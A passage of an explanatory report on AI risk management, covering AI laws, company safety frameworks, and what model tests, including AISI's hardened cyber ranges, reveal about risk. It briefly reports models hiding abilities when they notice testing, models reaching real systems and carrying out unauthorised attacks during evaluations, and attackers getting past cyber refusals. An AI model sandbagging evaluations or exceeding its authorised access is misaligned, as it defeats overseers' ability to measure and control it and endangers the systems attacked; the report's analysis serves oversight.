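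This is a reasonable way to start when nobody knows what the right limits are, but unless the state can check on developers, it would mostly have to trust them. Singer and colleagues say California still needs to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. California's choices also matter elsewhere because New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

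### Colorado: two duties, both repealed

Colorado's 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, separated management from assessment more clearly than any of these. It aimed to prevent discrimination where AI played a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as whether to offer them a job, a loan or a home. Organisations using AI in this way would have had two main duties.

They would have needed a risk management programme that set out the principles, processes and staff they used to find, document and reduce the risk of discrimination. Like Article 9, the law required them to review and update the programme throughout the system's life. The programme had to be reasonable given the organisation's size, the system's use, and NIST's AI framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or something comparable.

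They would also have had to complete an impact assessment for each system every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. Each assessment would have described the system's purpose, benefits and data, any foreseeable risk of discrimination and the steps taken against it, how well the system performed, and how the organisation was monitoring it.

An employer with five AI tools would have needed five assessments but possibly only one risk management programme. The assessments would have recorded what the employer knew about each tool, and the programme would have determined who read them and what happened next. An attorney general who found a good assessment of a discriminatory tool could have asked why the programme had let the employer keep using it.

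Neither duty took effect. After businesses complained about the cost, legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions, which applies from January 2027. The new law gives people notices, explanations and a chance to ask for human review, but drops the duties to run a risk management programme and carry out impact assessments. A rejected applicant may learn why a tool turned them down, but the employer will not have to look across thousands of applicants for a pattern that no single applicant could see.

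### Can a violation of rights be an "acceptable risk"?

Both Article 9 and Colorado's original law apply methods from safety engineering to people's rights. Karen Yeung, a legal scholar at the University of Birmingham, objects that fundamental rights don't fit the language of acceptable risk. Engineers accept some risk of injury because no machine is perfectly safe, and they judge it by probability and severity. But under European human rights law, anyone justifying interference with a right such as privacy must show that the interference was allowed by law, served a legitimate aim, and was necessary and proportionate.

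Suppose a welfare agency uses AI to choose 1,000 of its 100,000 claimants for home visits to look for fraud. If the agency could have found the same fraud by checking records it already held, none of the visits was necessary. A risk manager might think 1% is low, but even cutting the number to ten would not justify the visits that remained.

Severity is also hard to apply. The draft European standard counts "interference" with a fundamental right as harm, even if the person suffers no detriment and never finds out. Reading someone's private file, for example, interferes with their privacy. It isn't clear how to rate that harm on a scale designed for cuts, burns and deaths.

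The best reply is that a provider can build the legal test into its criteria. The draft distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, which the law allows others to limit under certain conditions. For the welfare agency, the criterion might be that the system never recommends a visit when a records check would do. Probability then has a different use, which is to estimate how often the system will break that rule. Somebody has to make that estimate before the agency uses the system, because software makes mistakes. The law forbids every act of age discrimination, but an inspector would still want to know whether a hiring tool commits two a year or 2,000.

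This reply justifies using risk management to prevent violations, but not treating the remaining violations as permitted. A provider may decide that the chance of error is low enough to release a system, but anyone whose rights the system violates still has a claim. Yeung's objection also applies to who sets the criteria. Courts normally decide whether an interference with rights is proportionate after hearing both sides, whereas Article 9 leaves the first judgement to a company that wants to sell the system.

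### What a regulator can enforce

An assessment duty is easy to check because an authority can see whether the council completed its Article 27 assessment on time, covered every item and kept it up to date. The authority can punish the council for a missing assessment, but not for a complete one that reveals a high risk.

A management duty also covers what the organisation did with the findings. Under Article 9, an authority can ask for the provider's criteria, the reasons for its decision, and the data it has collected since release. The provider must also reduce risks as far as technically feasible, so setting lenient criteria is not enough to protect it. If a competitor has halved the same age gap by retraining its model, the authority has good evidence that the provider could have done more. The drawback is that the authority needs people who understand the technology well enough to make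 that argument.

| Duty | What the authority can challenge | What the organisation decides |
|---|---|---|
| Article 27 | A missing, incomplete or outdated assessment | Whether the risk is too high to use the system |
| Article 9 | Failure to reduce risks as far as feasible, justify the remaining risk or monitor the system | The criteria for acceptable risk, at least initially |
| Article 55 | Inadequate assessment or mitigation | The criteria and the methods, subject to the Commission's view |
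| SB 53 | Missing or misleading publications and reports, or failure to follow the framework | The thresholds, the mitigations and whether to release |

Penalties also differ. A provider that breaches Article 9 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That maximum does not cover breaches of Article 27, so member states generally decide how to punish a missing assessment. The 2026 amendments change this only for systems that the AI Office supervises, where it can fine an operator for breaking any applicable provision. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to the same maximum. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, while the European maximum for a company with revenue of $10 billion would be $300 million.

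Under the Act, a national authority can also order a provider to deal with the risk if a high-risk system complies with the rules but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk that the Commission found when evaluating a model, or to restrict or withdraw the model. SB 53 gives California's attorney general no such power. A developer that follows its published framework and reports honestly has complied with SB 53, even if its model is dangerous.

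## Are AI companies' safety frameworks risk management?

Safety frameworks are only partly risk management. A safety framework is a developer's policy for handling severe risks from its most advanced models. Most frameworks describe tests, safeguards and rules about who makes decisions. But researchers who graded 12 of them in 2025 found none with a limit that combined the probability of a harm with its severity. A company can follow such a framework, and even add expensive safeguards, without estimating the risk.

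Critics often say that AI companies confuse assessing risk with managing it. This charge covers three separate mistakes:

- Taking a model test for a risk assessment. A company finds that its model answers 70% of a set of virology questions correctly and reports the score as the risk. The score doesn't show how likely it is that somebody will use the model to start an outbreak.
- Taking an assessment for management. A company estimates the chance of an outbreak and publishes the figure, but nobody has to do anything about it.
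- Calling a process "risk management" when it lacks one of the six functions. A company tests its model, adds safeguards and monitors users, but never says how much risk would be too much.

Safety frameworks mostly avoid taking assessment for management, because they connect test results to actions. The other two mistakes are much more common.

### The 2023 dispute

In September 2023 ARC Evals (now METR), a non-profit that tested AI models, proposed that developers adopt "responsible scaling policies". A developer would state which abilities its safeguards could handle, test its models for more dangerous ones, and pause if a model reached them before better safeguards were ready.

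Anthropic published the first such policy that month. It defined a series of "AI Safety Levels" and the safeguards each required. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI.

A month later Siméon Campos, who was helping to write AI standards in Europe, compared these policies with ISO 31000 in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023). He made three main objections.

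The policies didn't give numerical likelihoods. Anthropic wrote that a model at its third safety level was "unlikely" to be able to survive by itself in the outside world. Campos pointed out that "unlikely" could mean one in ten or one in 1,000, so if the event happened, nobody could tell whether the company had misjudged the risk or had bad luck. He raised a similar objection to an example threshold from ARC Evals, at which AI would let most people with a life sciences degree match specialists at developing a bioweapon. Without a limit on the harm itself, nobody could say whether it would be acceptable if AI let only 10% of them do so.

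The policies also named some dangers without describing a systematic search for others, such as those that arise when several abilities combine. Campos noted that nuclear accidents have often taken engineers by surprise.

Finally, Campos objected to an escape clause. ARC Evals would let a developer exceed its own limits if it feared that less careful companies would otherwise get ahead, provided it justified this to its board, its employees and the authorities. He thought every company would see itself as the careful one. Anthropic's version of the clause was weaker, but he still didn't think a company should decide whether to increase a catastrophic risk to everyone else.

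Campos wanted to keep the model tests but use them for monitoring, not as a substitute for risk assessment. He proposed that independent forecasters and risk experts estimate risks, such as the yearly chance that a particular government would steal a model and the consequences if it did, and publish their methods and results.

Campos overstated what ISO 31000 requires. He wrote that its risk criteria ensure that safeguards bring risks below acceptable levels, but an organisation following the standard may knowingly keep a high risk and may use descriptions instead of numbers. He wanted something closer to nuclear regulation, which he also cited. His main point still holds, because under ISO 31000 an organisation should decide in advance how much risk it will take, and a list of dangerous abilities doesn't set that limit.

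Two other works from 2023 supported parts of his case. In *Risk Assessment at AGI Companies*, Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett reviewed ten techniques from other industries that AI developers could use: three for identifying risks, five for analysing them and two for evaluating them. In the Delphi technique, for instance, experts make separate estimates, read each other's anonymised reasons and then revise their figures. In a bow tie analysis, analysts draw a diagram with a dangerous event in the middle, its causes on one side and its consequences on the other, and mark the safeguards that could interrupt each path. Koessler and Schuett said these techniques would be obvious to risk professionals and insufficient for catastrophic risks from AI, but that companies should not skip them. Their review makes it harder to defend treating a model test as the whole assessment, because methods for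 much of the remaining work already existed.

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the security company Trail of Bits, made a more basic criticism in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. She argued that AI researchers had borrowed safety engineering's terms and changed their meaning, especially by equating safety with a model doing what its developers intend, even though such a model can still injure people.

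Safety engineers begin by defining where and how a system will operate, because its hazards depend on its use. A language model that drafts office emails has different hazards from the same model advising paramedics. Khlaaf therefore wanted assessors to define an "operational design domain", a term from self-driving cars, before assessing a general-purpose model. This helps with intended uses such as advising paramedics, but it helps less against someone who steals the model or uses it to plan an attack, because an attacker will ignore the domain's limits.

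Defenders of responsible scaling policies replied that safety commitments couldn't wait until someone was able to calculate the risk. ARC Evals argued that a conditional promise could appeal to people who disagreed about how dangerous AI was. Someone who expects a model that can help make a bioweapon next year and someone who expects it in 20 years can agree that a developer should have strong safeguards before building one. If the model is 20 years away, the promise places little burden on the developer in the meantime.

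Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, wrote in October 2023 that even very good policies would not eliminate the risk, and that a lasting, enforced, global pause would reduce it further. But he thought a pause would be costly and hard to achieve, and that the policies could provide most of its benefit. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, called the policies "pauses done right", because they would set conditions for resuming development as well as for stopping it.

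In a comment on Campos's post, Hubinger agreed that the existing policies were insufficient, but said this wasn't what the two sides disagreed about. He thought putting such policies into law would make stronger laws easier to pass later. Campos feared that dangerous models would arrive before legislators had time to improve a weak law.

Both sides were partly right. GovAI says that company frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules, and the EU's Code of Practice calls for more than the 2023 policies did, including measurable levels of risk. But the escape clause that worried Campos now has a larger role in Anthropic's policy than it did in 2023.

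### From a limit on harm to a target for safeguards

Campos later co-wrote a detailed alternative, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). It divides risk management into identification, analysis and evaluation, treatment, and governance (deciding who makes decisions and who checks them). Its main contribution is a way to connect a limit on harm to the results of model tests.

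A developer first sets a "risk tolerance", preferably as a probability and a severity over a given period. It then describes the steps that could lead to the harm and estimates the likelihood of each. It uses this risk model to set thresholds for two kinds of indicator. A "key risk indicator" measures something that makes harm more likely, such as an AI model's score on hacking tasks. A "key control indicator" measures how well the safeguards work. If the AI model reaches the risk threshold, the safeguards must reach the control threshold.

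A hypothetical developer accepts at most a 1% chance per year that criminals will use its model to cause $500 million in damage. Its analysts expect 20 criminal groups to try each year, and estimate that a group that gets past the safeguards has a 1% chance of causing that much damage. The safeguards can therefore fail against at most 5% of the groups, because 20 × 5% × 1% is 1%. If a new model doubles a group's chance of success to 2%, the permitted failure rate falls to 2.5%. The developer can thus calculate the target for its safeguards once it has set its risk tolerance and measured the model's ability.

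If the developer can't meet the target, Campos and colleagues say it must pause development until it can. They propose doing most of this work before the final training run, partly because strong security takes a long time to build and partly because a release date creates pressure to compromise. In principle, they want regulators to set the risk tolerance through a democratic process, as aviation regulators do. Until then, they say companies should set and publish their own after consulting the public.

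The estimates are the difficult part. If experts can say only that a group's chance of success is between 0.3% and 3%, the permitted failure rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 1.7%, and the developer might not know whether its safeguards were good enough. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that it is still hard to quantify how test results relate to harm, and would let a developer describe the severity as a scenario for now. Even a rough analysis is useful, because outsiders can see which estimate the decision depends on and dispute it.

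### Grading twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used this proposal to grade 12 companies that had published frameworks after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. It derived 65 criteria from the proposal and gave equal weight to risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance.

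A company scored 0% on a criterion that its framework didn't mention, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Statements worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed it for consistency.

| | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
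|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Median of the 12 companies | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best existing practice on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row shows the score a company would get if it copied the best framework on each criterion. It would still score only 39% for analysis and evaluation, compared with 75% for governance. Companies can borrow committees and reporting lines from other industries, but they have few examples to follow when estimating the risk from a new kind of model.

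Some companies defined part of a risk limit. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but didn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as stopping 99% of attempts to get around them. None scored above 10% for trying to discover unfamiliar kinds of risk. Stelling and colleagues considered xAI's risk model the best in any of the frameworks. It listed five steps by which someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon.

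The scores measure written commitments, so a careful company with a short document could score lower than a careless one with a long document. Companies also don't always keep these commitments. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without publishing the test results its framework had promised. Stelling and colleagues also gave credit for having a threshold even if the company had set it too high. Their ranking depends on the choice to score written commitments. Meta finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, a project that assessed the companies' wider safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

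The study isn't an independent check on Campos's criticism either, because he co-wrote it and its criteria came from his own proposal. SaferAI, the organisation behind both documents, also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Nobody graded an airline or a nuclear operator on the same 65 criteria, so it is hard to say how bad 34% is. The individual findings are more informative than the totals, because the study supports each score with quotations and reasons that readers can check against the frameworks.

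### Why the gaps are hard to close

Some of the gaps would be difficult for any company to close. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi and colleagues sort the unsolved problems into three types:

- Scientists and engineers don't agree on the answer.
- AI practice conflicts with established risk management or poses a challenge to it.
- People agree on what to do, but organisations aren't doing it properly.

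One review was motivated by the view, which it did not measure, that new safety practices for AI are often out of line with established risk management and may even undermine it. Capability thresholds show how this could happen. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. A company tests its model, compares the result with the threshold and announces that the model has passed. This resembles risk evaluation, so people may not notice that the company has neither estimated a risk nor set a limit on one. The threshold can stand in for a risk limit only if somebody has shown that models below it are safe enough and that the planned safeguards are adequate for models above it.

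The classification helps show who could fix each gap. The lack of credible probabilities for catastrophes is largely a scientific problem, so blaming one company for it would be unfair. Using capability thresholds in place of risk limits conflicts with established practice. The lack of a search for unfamiliar risks looks more like a failure of implementation, because other industries have methods for it, several of which Koessler and Schuett described in 2023. Ziosi and colleagues likewise report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

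### What the leading frameworks contain now

Anthropic has changed its policy the most. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which Stelling and colleagues graded, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic (2026) replaced it with a third version in February 2026 and has since revised that version several times. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the newest on 2 December.

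The policy covers four kinds of danger: AI that helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, AI that helps expert teams develop new ones, AI that could sabotage important work, and AI that greatly speeds up research. For each, it gives a capability threshold, the company's own plans, and a safety standard it recommends for the whole industry. It says the company can't commit to following those recommendations on its own.

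Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that covers more than its models' abilities. For each danger, the company analyses the risk that remains after safeguards and states whether it has crossed the relevant threshold and met the recommended standard. It must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks and how its safeguards have changed since the previous report. The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" approve the report and decide what to do.

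OpenAI's policy is its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is its Frontier Safety Framework. The table's entries for these two companies combine Stelling and colleagues' 2025 findings with the changes and decisions the companies announced in 2026. "Yes" means the framework commits the company to the work, and "partly" means something important is missing.

| Function | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
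|---|---|---|---|
| Setting criteria | Partly: has a safety standard, but doesn't promise to meet it alone | Partly: defines severe harm, but not an acceptable probability | Partly: sets capability levels, but doesn't define "severe harm" |
| Identifying | Partly: names four dangers and must explain its choice, but doesn't commit to a search for new ones | Partly: publishes its reasons for including risks, but has no search for new kinds | Partly: covers a wide range of known risks, but has no search for new kinds |
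| Analysing | Yes: must analyse the remaining risk from each danger | Partly: mainly measures capability | Partly: measures capability and considers some outside information |
| Evaluating | Yes: compares its position with the standard, and risks with benefits | Partly: compares capability with "High" and "Critical" thresholds | Partly: compares capability with its set levels |
| Treating | Yes, but a promise to delay depends on competitors | Yes: requires stronger safeguards at higher levels | Partly: lists safeguards that it "may" use |
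| Monitoring | Yes: reports every three to six months | Partly: monitors use, but not clearly for new risks | Partly: monitors use, but leaves some updates to its discretion |

All three frameworks go beyond assessment, since each leads to some kind of action. But their risk criteria are inadequate, which affects the functions that follow. Without a limit on risk, a company can judge its model only against a capability threshold or its own view of the benefits.

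### Which criticisms the companies have answered

Anthropic partly answered the complaint about likelihoods in its *Risk Report* (August 2026), which sets out a chain of claims about the danger from misaligned models, meaning models with goals their developers didn't intend. One claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company hasn't detected is "very unlikely". Another is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. Critics can now say which claim seems weak, which they couldn't do when a company published only test scores.

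Campos's objection to the word "unlikely" still applies to any such phrase without a probability range. Suppose "somewhat likely" means that the safeguards would work 60% of the time. The chance of a catastrophe by this route is then 0.4% if "very unlikely" means 1%, but 4% if it means 10%.

The companies have also made some thresholds more precise. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the pace of AI progress, plausibly because of automation. Google DeepMind had only one level for most dangers when Stelling and colleagues graded it. *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Google had added lower, "tracked" levels for misalignment and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These lower levels give the company an earlier warning and more time to prepare safeguards. But even a precise capability threshold does not set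 a limit on harm.

The frameworks do affect how companies act. In August 2026 OpenAI had early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*), and in September it confirmed that the model did (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The designation meant OpenAI needed stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power.

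Google initially withheld its Gemini 4 Argon model from the general public, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A month later, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covered threat modelling, outside testing and monitoring after launch, as well as the model's capabilities. These examples count against the claim that companies merely test their models and then continue as planned.

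The criticism about identification mostly still applies, because defending a list of threats is different from searching for missing ones. Anthropic must now explain how it chooses which dangers to assess, and in its August report it argues that its account of the threats is sufficient. Outsiders can challenge this reasoning.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor had developed the same dangerous abilities without equivalent protection, and OpenAI's framework had a similar provision. Anthropic has since expanded this escape clause and made competition central to its policy. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have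 one.

This argument may be correct, but if every company judges its own risk by comparison with its rivals, they can all stay within their policies while the total risk rises. To provide some protection against abuse, Anthropic requires itself to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. If the comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

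Anthropic's long-term answer is regulation that applies to every developer. Its chief executive called for laws requiring risk assessment, testing, auditing and limits on the speed of development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards could keep up. The pause is a clear example of risk treatment, and it shows that a company can do more than its policy commits it to do.

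Companies can also change their own thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds, and that Grok 4 exceeded them on cybersecurity tests when it came out in July 2025. The final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds. Anthropic has changed its thresholds too, but it publishes a change log and marked-up copies of each revision, so outsiders can see what it changed and when.

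Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework just as Astra approached the "Critical" threshold. There can be good reasons for this, since the old rules were written before models had such abilities. But OpenAI will have relaxed its limits if the new framework would require fewer or weaker safeguards for a model like Astra than the old one did.

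## What can testing a model say about risk?

Testing a model can show that the model has a dangerous ability, or estimate the maximum rate at which it makes a particular mistake. It can't show how much harm will follow, because that also depends on who gets the model, what they do with it, whether the safeguards work and who is exposed. A model evaluation is therefore evidence for risk analysis.

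*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes capabilities as sources of risk and test scores as inputs to a risk model. It argues that decision-makers need the model's output expressed as harm and its likelihood. Most thresholds in safety frameworks depend on capability tests, so the number of steps between a test score and a harm matters.

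### The chain from a score to a harm

Suppose a model breaks into a simulated company network during a test. An analyst who wants to know the risk to real companies has six more questions to answer.

| Link | Question |
|---|---|
| Ability under test | Can the model break into the test network? |
| Ability in use | Can it do the same to a real network, with the tools and time an attacker would have? |
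| Access | Can an attacker get hold of the model? |
| Intent or triggering failure | Does the attacker try, or does the model start an attack by itself? |
| Safeguards | Do the refusals, monitoring and account bans fail? |
| Exposure | Does the target have weaknesses, and no defender who would react in time? |
| Severity | How much damage follows? |

The analyst can write the chain as a product of conditional probabilities. T is the test result, U means that the model has the ability in real use, A that an attacker has access, I that the attacker tries (or that the model sets off the harm itself), F that the safeguards fail, and E that the target is exposed:

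P(harm | T) = P(U | T) × P(A | U) × P(I | U, A) × P(F | U, A, I) × P(E | U, A, I, F)

Each factor is the probability of one link if all the earlier ones hold. Multiplying their product by the severity gives the expected harm. The test result mainly informs P(U | T), and the analyst needs other evidence for the other factors.

In this invented example, 200 criminal groups could each attempt one attack a year, and a successful attack costs its victim $10 million. The developer either keeps the model on its own servers or publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download.

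| | On the developer's servers | Weights published |
|---|---|---|
| Ability in use | 90% | 90% |
| Access | 50% | 100% |
| The group tries | 20% | 20% |
| Safeguards fail | 10% | 100% |
| The target is exposed | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of a successful attack, per group per year | 0.27% | 5.4% |
| Expected damage per year, all 200 groups | $5.4 million | $108 million |

The test score is the same in both columns, but the risk is 20 times higher in the second.

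The probabilities have to be conditional because the links affect each other. Groups that attempt an attack probably know more than the average user about getting around safeguards, so the safeguards will fail more often against them. Publishing the weights might also lead more groups to try. An analyst who multiplied the average probability for each link would make the mistake that Leveson warned about in discussing Bhopal.

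Some chains don't need an attacker, and for these the analyst has to estimate how often the model misbehaves during ordinary work. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. In September, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through software suppliers more often than the company's earlier models.

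### What 300 clean tests prove

Even the first factor is hard to estimate when harm comes from rare failures. If a model fails each of n independent tests with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. When no failures are seen, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a bound of about 3/n, because ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p.

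Suppose the medical chatbot's developer retrains it, then tests it on 300 urgent cases, and it misses none. The upper bound on the miss rate is 3/300, or 1%. With 4,000 urgent conversations a month, the chatbot could miss up to 40. If 5% of those misses end in serious harm, that makes two serious harms a month. A perfect score on 300 cases is therefore not enough to show that the chatbot is within the company's limit of one.

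The true miss rate may be far below 1%. To show by testing alone that the chatbot meets the limit, the company would need 600 tests without a miss. If it expected to see one miss, it would need about 950, because the upper bound on the miss rate after one miss in n tests is roughly 4.7/n. Alternatively, it could keep the nurses, who catch 80% of misses and would cut the upper bound from two harms a month to 0.4.

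The same arithmetic makes testing impractical for rare catastrophes. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure, and aviation's limit of one in a billion would take three billion.

These estimates assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the company wrote 30 cases and reworded each of them ten times, the chatbot might pass or fail all ten versions of a case together. In the worst case, the company has only 30 independent tests, so the bound is about 10%, or 20 serious harms a month. Or suppose every test case describes symptoms clearly, while 10% of real users with urgent conditions write vaguely. If the chatbot misses a fifth of those users, it misses 80 a month and causes four serious harms. Adding more clearly written test cases would not reveal this problem.

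Old tests can mislead in the other direction, by overstating how well a model handles newer problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39% on a version with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a software company's blog.

Test results are harder to interpret when a model can recognise tests. TC260's framework cites reports of models that hid their abilities when they noticed they were being tested. If a model is careful only when it detects a test, 3,000 clean results are no better evidence than 300 of how it behaves elsewhere. Success is more informative, because a model that completes a hacking task has proved that it has the ability. A model that fails may lack the ability, be hiding it, or just have had poor tools.

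### A hardened network with no planted way in

On 1 December 2026, AISI published an unusually clear demonstration of a dangerous ability, using "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier range, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company. AISI reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts. AISI said it could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

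AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger defences than the April range and, unlike that range, no deliberately planted route in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The defences include software that watches each computer for attacks, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and a separate workstation for administrators.

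Each model started on a computer that could reach the network, but the model had no login for the company's systems. It had to recover the administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the research department's part of the network. Constantin (2026) reports the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
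|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, so if the runs were independent, its true success rate on this range is probably at least 78% (the 95% lower bound). Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

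The result shows that these models can find a way through a hardened network without human help. Attempts are also cheap, at $16,800 for a hundred runs at the median cost. Low costs tend to increase both the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes.

The tests don't show how often the models would succeed against a real company, because the test conditions affect several links in the chain. The table pairs each condition that Zorz and Constantin report with its likely effects.

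| Test condition | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards | Overstates what ordinary users could do, but not what a thief could do with a stolen, unprotected copy |
| Neither people nor AI responded to alerts | Overstates success against companies with active defenders |
| AISI turned off some Windows protections, and the systems lacked recent patches | Overstates success against up-to-date networks |
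| A router error let the models pose as computers inside the network | Overstates success from the intended starting point |
| The network had no real users, old equipment or cloud services | Could go either way: users and old equipment give attackers openings, while cloud services may add defences |
| No human guided the models | May understate what a skilled attacker could do with them |

These effects push the result in different directions, so nobody can correct for them by lowering it by a fixed amount. They also matter more to some organisations than others. The range had no defenders, which makes the result less relevant to a bank with security staff on duty all night than to a small manufacturer with nobody watching its network.

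The range also does not measure severity. The models only had to obtain the password hash, and the damage from a real break-in would depend on what the attacker did next and how quickly the company recovered.

The NCSC responded in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to Zorz, it urged them to revisit their risk assessments. This is a sensible way to use the result, because AISI has measured an ability once for everyone, and each organisation can combine that evidence with what it knows about its own exposure and the damage an intruder could do.

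### Attacks don't simply follow the best model

In June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries, which include Britain and the United States, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. Martin reported that by late September software makers had issued patches at record rates, but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared.

Two months later the NCSC announced a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that their tools gave them no new capability (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, largely because hacking software was widely available and attackers could combine it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. An analyst watching only the top scores on hacking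 tests would have missed this, because the change was mainly in access and cost.

Researchers can also measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. When AISI compared models on 70 cyber tasks, two open-weight models matched the best closed models of four to five months earlier, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. At the start of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. AISI cautioned that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability. Still, an analyst should assume that an ability one company now keeps behind safeguards may later appear in a model anyone can download.

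A safeguard's refusal rate alone isn't enough to tell how often a determined attacker will get through. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made 20 independent attempts against a 91.5% refusal rate, the chance of at least one success would be about 83%. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and is stricter with users it considers risky, so it might stop the attacker sooner.

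### Estimating the whole chain

Risk modelling is meant to cover every causal link between a hazard and a harm. Touzet and colleagues define it as two connected tasks, describing those links and estimating the likelihood and severity of each path. They argue that estimates give an incomplete picture without scenarios, and that people need the estimates to weigh one option against another.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, turn this into six steps, which they developed mainly for cyberattacks:

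1. Choose the scenarios. Their lists of attackers, targets and methods give 560 combinations, which they narrow down using past incidents and plausibility.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage.
3. Estimate the risk without AI, so that it is possible to see how much AI adds.
4. Choose tests that provide evidence about each of these quantities.
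5. Ask experts how the quantities would change with a model of a given ability.
6. Combine the estimates in a simulation.

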